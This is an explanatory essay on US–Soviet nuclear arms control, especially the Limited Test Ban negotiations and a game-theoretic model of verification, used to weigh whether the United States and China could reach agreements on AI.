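# US–Soviet arms control as evidence that ideological enemies can cooperate on dangerous technology

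## The argument and the rivalry it appeals to

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three major treaties on nuclear weapons. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 they agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 they agreed to work against the spread of these weapons to other countries, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they limited their defenses against each other's missiles. They signed all three during the Cold War, the rivalry of roughly 1947 to 1991 in which each government believed that the other's political system was illegitimate and would eventually fail.

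People who want the United States and China to cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these treaties. Usually they are answering a particular claim, that a democracy cannot make deals with an autocracy and that talk of a US–Chinese agreement on AI is therefore a waste of time. Set out in steps, their reply runs:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies, about as completely as two states can be.
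2. They nevertheless made binding agreements about the most dangerous technology that either of them had.
3. So ideological enmity does not by itself rule out binding agreements on dangerous technology, including agreements between the United States and China on AI.

The argument offers a counterexample to the claim that ideological enemies can *never* bind themselves to limits on dangerous technology. Because that claim is universal, a single treaty between the superpowers would have been enough to refute it.

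The Cold War record refutes the claim that ideological enemies can never cooperate on dangerous technology, but it proves very little else. It cannot show that an agreement on AI is likely. Nor can it show that ideology was no obstacle, since two less hostile powers in the same position might have signed earlier or banned more. The superpowers may also have reached their treaties because of circumstances unrelated to how they felt about each other. If those circumstances are missing for AI, the record still refutes the claim but is of no practical use.

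Enemies can agree on arms control but mostly don't, judging by a rough count in *Enemies in Agreement* by the political scientist Jane Vaynman. She catalogued arms control agreements from the earliest identifiable one, in 1713, and found about 225. That is fewer than one a year worldwide and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, even though the count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Vaynman treats the rarity as a puzzle, because arms races are expensive and both sides could often do better by agreeing.

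### What each side believed about the other

The argument depends on the superpowers having been real ideological enemies. If they were ordinary rivals who used hostile rhetoric, their treaties are weak evidence that ideological enemies can cooperate.

The standard source for the American view of the rivalry is *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy report that went to President Truman in April 1950. It unnerved Truman and at first seemed headed for obscurity, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, but the Korean War then made it a foundation of US policy. *NSC 68* describes a struggle between freedom and slavery, and says of the Soviet value system that "no other value system is so wholly irreconcilable with ours." It attributes to the Soviet Union "a new fanatic faith" and a design to subvert or destroy the governments of the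 non-Soviet world. It predicts no lasting relief until the Soviet system itself changes, and calls for American policy to bring about that change by means short of war.

The Soviet view was nearly a mirror image. Andrei Zhdanov (1947), in *Report on the international situation to the Cominform*, told an assembly of European communist parties that the world had split into two camps, an imperialist one led by the United States and an anti-imperialist one around the Soviet Union. By January 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was stating the doctrine more confidently. In a speech that month, published as *For New Victories for the World Communist Movement* (1963), he endorsed a statement by 81 communist parties that defined the age as one of "struggle between the two opposed social systems". He said the worldwide victory of socialism was "inevitable by virtue of the laws of history" and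 no longer far off. He also promised to support armed uprisings against colonial rule, two and a half years before his government signed the test ban.

The enmity was real, but both doctrines allowed for agreements with the enemy. Zhdanov said in the same speech that the two systems would coexist for a long time and could cooperate if each side reciprocated and kept its word. Khrushchev reasoned that war between states was unnecessary because communism's victory was historically inevitable, and that working people would be the first to suffer in a nuclear war. He therefore favored disarmament and peaceful coexistence, which he defined as "a form of intense economic, political and ideological struggle". A communist who accepted this could sign a treaty with Washington without conceding anything about capitalism.

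*NSC 68* looks like a harder case. The National Security Council held that Washington must assume Soviet bad faith, and that nobody could negotiate effective international control of atomic energy until Soviet policy changed drastically. This forecast concerned a much broader plan than the test ban. An international authority would own and run the world's atomic industry "from the mine to the last use" of the material, and its inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union. The superpowers never agreed to that, so the forecast held up on its own terms despite the test ban.

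The National Security Council was more flexible on smaller matters. It expected that Washington would sometimes want to negotiate with Moscow on "various specific issues". Since the Kremlin would presumably cheat wherever it could do so safely, any agreement had to be enforceable, or the United States had to be able to detect a violation and respond to it. These conditions did not require trust, and in 1950 they already described roughly the sort of agreement that the United States would sign in 1963.

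### Arms control and the three treaties

Specialists use "arms control" more broadly than the many people who treat it as another word for disarmament. The usual definition comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In 1961, as Vaynman relates, they applied the term to all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Enmity is part of this definition, which covers a hotline between two capitals as well as a ceiling on missiles. That breadth matters for AI because some of the current proposals contain no ceilings.

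| Treaty | Signed | Parties | What it limited | Monitoring | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain at first; many others later | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each state's own sensors; no inspections | In force since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The same three and dozens of others at first; most of the world later | The spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the states without nuclear weapons | In force since 1970 |
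| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | Defenses against long-range missiles | Each side's own satellites and other sensors, which the other promised not to obstruct | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |

None of the three treaties in the table obliged Moscow to let in American inspectors. The superpowers monitored the test ban and the missile defense treaty by what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, used without entering the other's territory. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty involved on-site inspection, meaning visits by foreign or international inspectors, and the two powers required it of other countries but not of themselves.

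Some later agreements have lasted better than others. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on long-range weapons, in 2023. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has outlasted many of the two-country agreements.

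### Who cites the precedent, and for what

The best-known appeal to this history comes from Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 treaty as Richard Nixon's national security adviser. In the last year of his life, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They argued that even while racing each other, the superpowers "discovered islands of shared interests", such as keeping the bomb from other states and from terrorists. In their view, the United States and China were then the only two AI superpowers and had little time to do the same. They wanted President Biden and President Xi to compare their assessments of the risks in private, and then to appoint an advisory group of scientists and other experts. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow.

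They did not think the precedent supports a halt. They compared calls to pause AI, abolish it or place it under a world regulator to the American plan of 1946 to hand atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use against its survival. They also acknowledged that AI differs from the bomb. Private companies lead the work, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. States accepted limits on nuclear weapons where they could verify what the adversary was doing, and warheads and missiles can be counted. The most eminent advocates of the precedent thus grant that such verification may not be possible for AI, because "its deployment is difficult to observe".

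Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, also in *Foreign Affairs*, ask for much less, proposing neither a treaty nor a slowdown. They also use a different Cold War example, in which American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accident or theft on either side endangered both. They similarly want the United States and China to compare methods for "red teaming" (attacking a model's safeguards to find weak points) and for testing in the laboratory whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. The countries could also discuss filters and usage restrictions that sit outside the model. Specific attack tactics and the inner workings of models would stay secret.

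This kind of proposal barely depends on whether autocracies keep treaties, because it contains hardly anything to cheat on. The danger is that one side gives away too much. Knight and Singer consider that risk manageable, but they add the condition that China must build up its capacity for safety testing, because otherwise there will be little to exchange.

The historian Niall Ferguson makes the most ambitious proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper that gives his own view, Ferguson (2026) calls for a new détente founded on AI arms control and modeled on the relaxation of US–Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979. Much as the superpowers had tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States and China would use their joint lead in AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of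 unknown software vulnerabilities that spring.

By Ferguson's own account, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. China has not caught up in AI. Ferguson argues that this gives Beijing a reason to talk now, because the weaker side has to fear an American first move. That could be right, but it is a conjecture about Xi's reasoning, and in the one historical case at hand the weaker side waited for parity. In the same paper, Ferguson suggests that a fearful Beijing might prefer to seize control of Taiwan's chip industry.

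### The objection that China would sign and cheat

The bluntest reply to all three proposals came in July 2026 from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think that China is eager to sign an agreement, for two reasons.

Their main reason is that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that courts in the United States and allied countries would enforce a treaty, so companies there would more or less obey it, but that in China the Communist Party stands above the law and would make sure nobody obeyed. The treaty would then bind only one side. They say this happened with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and again with the Soviet Union, which had an "extremely poor track record of compliance". Their other reason is that China is behind, both in the leading models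 and in the hardware to run them, and a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows everyone down. They want Washington to deny China chips, software and expertise unilaterally, and otherwise to go as fast as it can.

This is a better objection to the numbered argument than "democracies can't deal with autocracies". Dodge and Hochberg can grant that Moscow signed three treaties and still dispute that they were "binding". Answering them requires showing that the Soviet Union mostly kept the agreements, or that the United States could catch a serious breach in time to respond.

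Dodge and Hochberg see Beijing in 2026 almost exactly as the National Security Council saw Moscow in 1950, as a government that would sign an agreement in order to cheat. The Council concluded that the United States should insist on agreements whose violation it could detect. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that there should be no agreement, because they think detection is hopeless. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, they argue, and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.) The disagreement therefore depends less on Chinese intentions than it first appears to. If the United States could detect cheating early, it could sign with a government that it expected to cheat, but without that ability even an honest-looking partner would be only a little safer.

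Some international relations scholars argue that arms control only records what powerful states already wanted to do, a view Vaynman reports without taking a side. If the superpowers gave up nothing they valued, their agreements were easy to keep and are weak evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI, where the leading states may have to give up something they want badly.

Both doubts lead back to the circumstances of the 1960s and early 1970s. Each superpower could observe much of what the other did from outside its borders. The two became mutually vulnerable, since each could do the other unacceptable harm and neither could prevent it. Both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Their scientists knew one another, especially through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together researchers from both blocs from 1957 onward. Crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962 had frightened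 the leaders on both sides. None of these conditions required either government to think better of the other. Some of them can also hold without the rest. Washington and Beijing might both want to keep the most dangerous models from third parties and still have no way to check what the other trains.

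## The Limited Test Ban Treaty: leaving out what could not be checked

American, British and Soviet diplomats began discussing a ban on all nuclear tests in 1955. They spent much of the next eight years arguing about how to distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, and in 1963 they settled for a treaty that allowed underground testing to continue.

### Fallout, and the quarrel over what came first

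In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a negotiating history from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the expected force as equal to 8 million tons of TNT and the actual force as about 15 million. Radioactive dust, or fallout, drifted far outside the area the Americans had thought dangerous and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, killing one of them. In a similar accident, radioactive rain from a Soviet test fell on Japan.

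The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Researchers who collected baby teeth found markedly more radioactive strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017). President Eisenhower worried about how the testing looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the bomb program, wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union.

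Moscow wanted a ban first and controls later, while Washington wanted the controls before it signed anything. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that nobody could test in secret because other countries would record any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied that detection was certain only for the largest weapons. How accurate each claim was depended on where the bomb exploded.

A bomb in the open air sends out a pressure wave and a burst of radio noise, and the wind carries its debris for thousands of kilometers. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA of technical talks in 1958, reports that both sides agreed on how easily they could pick this up. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers apart could collect the debris of a one-kiloton explosion within 5 to 20 days, and an aircraft could do it sooner. (A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of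 TNT. The Hiroshima bomb came to about 15.)

A nuclear explosion deep underground leaves its debris in the rock, so a distant observer can detect only a tremor. In September 1957 the United States set off the first underground nuclear explosion to contain all its debris, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of similar size, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the attempt to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty.

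Seismologists then had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, one block of rock slides past another, and at some stations the ground first moves down. The method required a clear signal at several stations, and background noise easily hides the first movement from a small tremor.

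### The network that the experts designed

On March 31, 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. Eisenhower called this a "gimmick" and proposed that scientists first find out whether anyone could monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, not a scientific one. He relented in May, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21.

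The experts agreed easily about tests in the air and the sea, so the size of the monitoring network depended on what was needed to detect underground tests. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of underground explosions down to one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a plan by William Penney, the head of the British delegation, with an easier target of five kilotons. It required 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each post might need some 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 of the posts would be on Soviet soil. Even then, between 20 and 100 tremors of that size would remain unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. The Western side wanted every unexplained tremor to lead to an inspection, and the Soviet side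 wanted a veto.

Many of the Americans arrived in Geneva suspecting that Moscow wanted a detection system weak enough to let it cheat, but Scoville left with the opposite impression. The Soviet scientists had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which made little sense for a government planning secret tests. They mainly resisted arrangements that would bring foreigners or aircraft into the country, and eventually gave way on several of these. Scoville predicted that the Soviet government would openly renounce a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating on it.

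### The moratorium and its end

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year while diplomats negotiated. All three powers hurried through extra tests that autumn. After November 3, 1958, none of them tested for almost three years.

This moratorium consisted only of public statements. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, although it did not. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did, and in May 1961 it added that French tests might force it to resume. On September 1, 1961, while neither the United States nor Britain was testing, the Soviet Union began its most extensive test series ever, which included a bomb with the force of more than 50 million tons of TNT. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere the following April.

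The Soviet test series gives some support to people who expect autocracies to cheat. Richards and Zavales say that the Soviet Union had obviously been preparing it for some time, and an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research took place during the moratorium. Still, Moscow violated no treaty, and it announced the resumption a day ahead, much as Scoville had predicted. The posts in Penney's plan would not have exposed the preparations, because they could only detect explosions.

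### Scientists who disagreed by nationality

The technical talks had meanwhile gone backward. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that new underground tests in Nevada suggested the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Then physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity would make its signal up to 300 times weaker, though another American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways around it.

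Scientists from both sides met again at the end of 1959. They interpreted the same measurements along national lines, as the historian of science Kai-Henrik Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Among other things they disputed the formula that connects the yield of a bomb, *Y* in kilotons, with the seismic magnitude *M* that it produces:

- American formula: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
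- Soviet formula: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

With base-ten logarithms, the formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge at lower yields. The first gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.65, and the second gives it 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than slightly stronger ones, so this modest difference greatly changed estimates of how many earthquakes could mask such a test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, and the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree.

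Later data supported those who had been optimistic about verification. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero. Soviet scientists had challenged the Air Force's numbers at the time, but Burr and Montford note that the Air Force kept its work so secret that the error took years to come out.

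The two governments still nearly reached a deal in 1960. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests above ground, along with underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that everyone also refrained from smaller tests during a joint research program. The leaders were to settle the length of that pause and the number of inspections at a summit in May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The treaty would have restricted the Soviet Union more tightly than either side realized. Seismologists later learned that a bomb of only about 2.5 kilotons produces a magnitude of 4.75 at the main Soviet test site, whereas it takes about 10 kilotons in Nevada.

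### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors would visit the area where a tremor seemed to have started and look for fresh excavations, recently used tunnels and signs of instruments. If they were suspicious enough, they might drill hundreds of feet down for radioactive rock. The two sides could not agree on how many of these on-site inspections to allow each year.

In 1960 Washington asked for 20 on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, based on a plan to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors above the threshold. Moscow offered three. In late 1961 it withdrew the offer and insisted that each country's own instruments were enough. Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. By then a Pentagon research program, Project Vela, had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above the threshold from about 100 a year to about 40,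 and Washington had reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections. Early in 1963 it lowered this to seven. In private, Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on AI, argues that Moscow's figure of three inspections and Washington's seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from seismology. The bargaining fits this account. Moscow never went above three, even when estimates of the number of suspicious tremors changed. The American figure fell as the science improved, but it had started from a choice to sample a fifth of the tremors, which seismology did not require. By 1963 the Senate mattered at least as much as the science. James Goodby, who worked on the American drafts, recalled in an interview with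 ADST, which records American diplomats' memories, that most of the team doubted the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections but thought five might pass.

In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the CIA director, John McCone, to expect 40 or 50 suspicious tremors a year. Intelligence might explain as many as half of them, according to McCone's *Memorandum for the File*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Suppose there were 40 tremors and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and recognized every test they visited, seven inspections would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one, and three would have a 34 percent chance. If intelligence had already ruled out 20 of the harmless tremors, three inspections would have a 60 percent chance, nearly as good as seven without that help.

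Real inspectors would have done worse, since Scoville expected evidence of a deep test to be very hard to find. But even on these generous assumptions, there is no clear number of visits at which a treaty becomes safe. Seven visits were better than three, but someone still had to decide whether the improvement was worth losing the treaty.

Khrushchev objected to inspectors because he regarded them as spies, and his objection had little to do with probabilities. He also admitted in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". More accurate seismology could not have relieved that fear.

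A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made matters worse. Khrushchev claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would do, which Dean denied. A Soviet official attributed a similar remark to Kennedy's science adviser. After visiting Moscow, the American editor Norman Cousins told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Soviet leaders had felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy turned down three, according to *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, another document from the Office of the Historian. In January 1963 the Americans tried to settle what inspectors could do before discussing numbers again. Goodby recalled that the Soviet diplomats would not discuss procedures until Washington accepted three inspections.

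### A treaty without underground tests

Western leaders had been proposing the solution, a partial ban, for four years by then. Eisenhower had offered a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, and in August 1962 they offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting underground tests. Khrushchev rejected all these offers. He objected that a partial ban would let the United States keep testing underground.

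On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev changed his position and called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides accepted that their own instruments were good enough to detect tests. American and British envoys arrived in Moscow two weeks later. They tried one last time for a complete ban, but Khrushchev refused even a single inspection, and they turned to the limited draft of 1962. The three countries agreed on a text within ten days, and their foreign ministers signed it on August 5.

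The treaty has five short articles. Its text does not mention verification, despite eight years of argument about control posts and inspectors. It forbids nuclear explosions in the three environments that Khrushchev had named, and any nuclear explosion elsewhere that would spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. The drafters added the debris clause to stop a country from covering a bomb with a little earth and calling it an underground test. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes, because nobody could reliably distinguish them from weapons tests. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

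Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he thought he would not get it without the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In April they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through an energetic program of tests "in all environments". They now supported the treaty on the condition that the government run an extensive program of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union violated the treaty, and improve its ability to detect violations. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the Chiefs' support had come "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on October 10.

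### Less fallout and more tests

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and together carried out about 70 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Fallout still declined sharply. It began to approach natural levels near the American test sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Underground testing, by contrast, increased. There had been only one fully contained underground test before the experts met in 1958. In the three decades after 1963, by Richards and Zavales's count, the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries carried out more than 1,500, or roughly one a week. They conclude that the treaty was a success for the environment but had little effect on weapons development. Burr and Montford argue that it contributed to the arms race by making underground testing routine. Kimball and Boese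 (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, add that ending the mushroom clouds also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban.

The superpowers gave up little by moving their tests underground. American strategy was shifting from the threat of massive retaliation to attacks on Soviet weapons, so the military had less use for the very large warheads that required atmospheric tests. The United States did give something up, though. The Joint Chiefs would have preferred to keep every option, and the physicist Edward Teller told the Senate that without atmospheric tests the country could not learn enough about the effects of its weapons. Moscow's record on atmospheric testing is also evidence against the charge, made by Dodge and Hochberg among others, that it signed agreements in order to break them. But the evidence is weak, since a violation would have been conspicuous and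 the Soviet Union could legally test underground.

Those who see the treaty as a first step point to what came after it. Kimball and Boese call it a precedent for later treaties and an example of bitter adversaries pursuing common interests. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), the State Department grants that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons but considers it an important precedent. The museum also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests in 1974, and a complete test ban in 1996, which has still not entered into force. The limited ban may have helped lead to these agreements, but they had causes of their own and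 might have happened anyway.

The evidence is firmer that a stricter treaty became technically possible in the years after 1963. Seismologists got a lot of practice from monitoring foreign underground tests. They learned to compare waves that travel through the earth with waves that spread along its surface, and found that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same apparent size. Richards and Zavales estimate that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network.

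A complete ban still took almost three more decades, so the difficulty of checking cannot have been the only reason the treaty allowed underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep testing underground and had made this a condition of their support. This limits what the treaty can prove about AI, because it restricted where the superpowers could test but left each free to build better bombs.

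## Why monitoring decides which agreements are possible

In 1963 the superpowers banned the nuclear tests that each could detect with its own instruments, but not those that would have required inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that most arms control follows this pattern, and uses a mathematical model of an arms agreement to explain why rivals sign so few.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of global GDP. If two rivals could foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could in principle agree to that outcome in advance and save the cost of the race, but they seldom do.

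Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government cannot easily prove how hard it would fight, but it can let its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time to prove that it is not building missiles. Governments almost never make that offer, and the fear of cheating alone does not explain why.

### The players and their choices

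The model has two players. B is a state that could build a new weapon, and A is a rival that would like to prevent this. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm and both can monitor, as the superpowers could.) A and B have a continuing dispute, over territory for example, and the stronger B becomes, the more A has to concede. Each period goes as follows:

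1. A either takes costly action against B or offers a settlement. Costly action could mean an invasion, sanctions or an arms buildup of A's own.
2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, B decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may succeed or fail. A always learns of a success, because B gains no bargaining power from a weapon that nobody knows about. After a failure B can try again.
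4. At the start of the next period, A may find out that B has been trying.

A has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages when B is closed. If B is open, A also gets inspections, overflights or reports, and is more likely to catch an attempt. Coe and Vaynman assume that A may miss a real violation but never gets a false alarm, such as the unexplained earthquakes in the test-ban talks. They expect a modest rate of false alarms not to change their results, and a high rate to make agreements harder to sustain.

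Without an agreement, B builds weapons and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. B stays closed to keep A from learning anything useful for a conflict, not to hide the weapons program, which A already assumes exists.

### What a closed deal requires

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm, A promises B a better settlement in return, and A monitors only from outside. Such a deal is possible if

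δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

where

- δ is the value today of a payoff that arrives one period later, as a fraction of its full value;
- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period;
- τ is the chance that A detects a period of secret arming that has not succeeded;
- *S* is the surplus, meaning how much better off A and B together are with the deal than they would be if it collapsed;
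- *k* is what one period of arming costs B;
- *G* is the cheater's gain, meaning how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. Arming costs *k* immediately and yields *G* one period later with probability λ. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. A can reward B's compliance with at most the whole surplus, because A would do better without the deal if it gave up any more. A can withdraw this reward only after learning that B has cheated. A learns this if the weapon appears, with probability λ, or if A catches an unsuccessful attempt, with probability τ(1 − λ).

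As an invented example, let δ = 0.95, *S* = 2, *k* = 0.05 and *G* = 5. If λ is 0.1, B's temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.425. B's expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The loss outweighs the temptation when τ is at least about 0.14, so A needs to catch only about one attempt in seven.

If λ is 0.3, the temptation rises to 1.375, the expected loss becomes 0.57 + 1.33τ, and τ must be at least about 0.61. Because B arms three times as fast as before, A has to be more than four times as likely to catch an attempt.

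The required τ also depends on the size of the gain. If *G* is 2.5 instead of 5 and λ stays at 0.3, the required τ falls from 0.61 to 0.07. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect that a treaty limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to zero. A few hidden warheads would strengthen a state with a hundred far less than a state that was supposed to have none.

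With the original gain of 5, even certain detection is not enough once λ exceeds about 0.41, because B would too often finish the weapon before A could react. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are too short for B to get far in any one of them. That assumption is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but more doubtful for software, including AI.

### What openness costs

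Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the "transparency requirement." If A cannot meet it by watching from outside, B can help by opening up. If openness only raised τ, B would have no reason to refuse, and A and B would always reach an agreement in the model.

But inspectors also learn things unrelated to the treaty. A team checking a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. If A learns enough, it may prefer exploiting the information to keeping the agreement. B can foresee this and will refuse to be that open. An open deal therefore also has a security requirement, which is that whatever A learns must not make conflict more attractive to A than the deal. The tension between this requirement and the transparency requirement is called the transparency–security trade-off. If the trade-off is severe, any inspections that would reassure A would endanger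 B, and there is no deal.

The security requirement can be written with the same symbols. Let *g* be how much better A would do by starting a conflict while B is open than by letting the deal collapse with B closed. Coe and Vaynman's condition then simplifies to

*g* ≤ *S* − λ*G* + *k*/δ

With the invented numbers, *g* can be as high as about 1.55 when λ is 0.1, but only about 0.55 when λ is 0.3. If B can arm quickly, it is more tempted to expel the inspectors and start building. B then needs a larger share of the surplus to stay in the deal, which leaves less to dissuade A from exploiting what the inspectors saw, so B can safely show less. Faster arming also means that A needs to see more, which makes an agreement harder still.

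Neither condition involves trust. In the model, B would arm without a deal, and A would exploit B's weaknesses if it gained by doing so. B complies because it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. The National Security Council had reasoned similarly in 1950. However, A must be able and willing to respond when it catches B cheating, which the model assumes.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a limited number of places, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few and make the material slowly. A ban on assembling the bombs would be much harder to monitor. Assembly is quick, small in scale, and similar to ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases.

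How much an inspection reveals also depends on the country. An inspection tells foreigners little they could not already find out if the press is free and private companies own the factories. In a country where the government controls the press and the army runs the factories, the same inspection may expose the condition of the economy, corruption among officials or discontent in the ranks. A secretive state therefore risks more by letting inspectors in. An open society is also easier to watch from outside, so its secretive rival has less need for inspections. Coe and Vaynman think this is why Washington kept asking for inspectors during the Cold War and Moscow kept refusing them.

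On this account, an autocracy is a difficult partner because it has more to hide, whatever its ideology. Refusing inspectors is also poor evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the organization that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

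The Iraqi case also shows the weakness of relying on a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying. This would avoid the trade-off only if the state believed that its enemy could not infiltrate the inspectorate.

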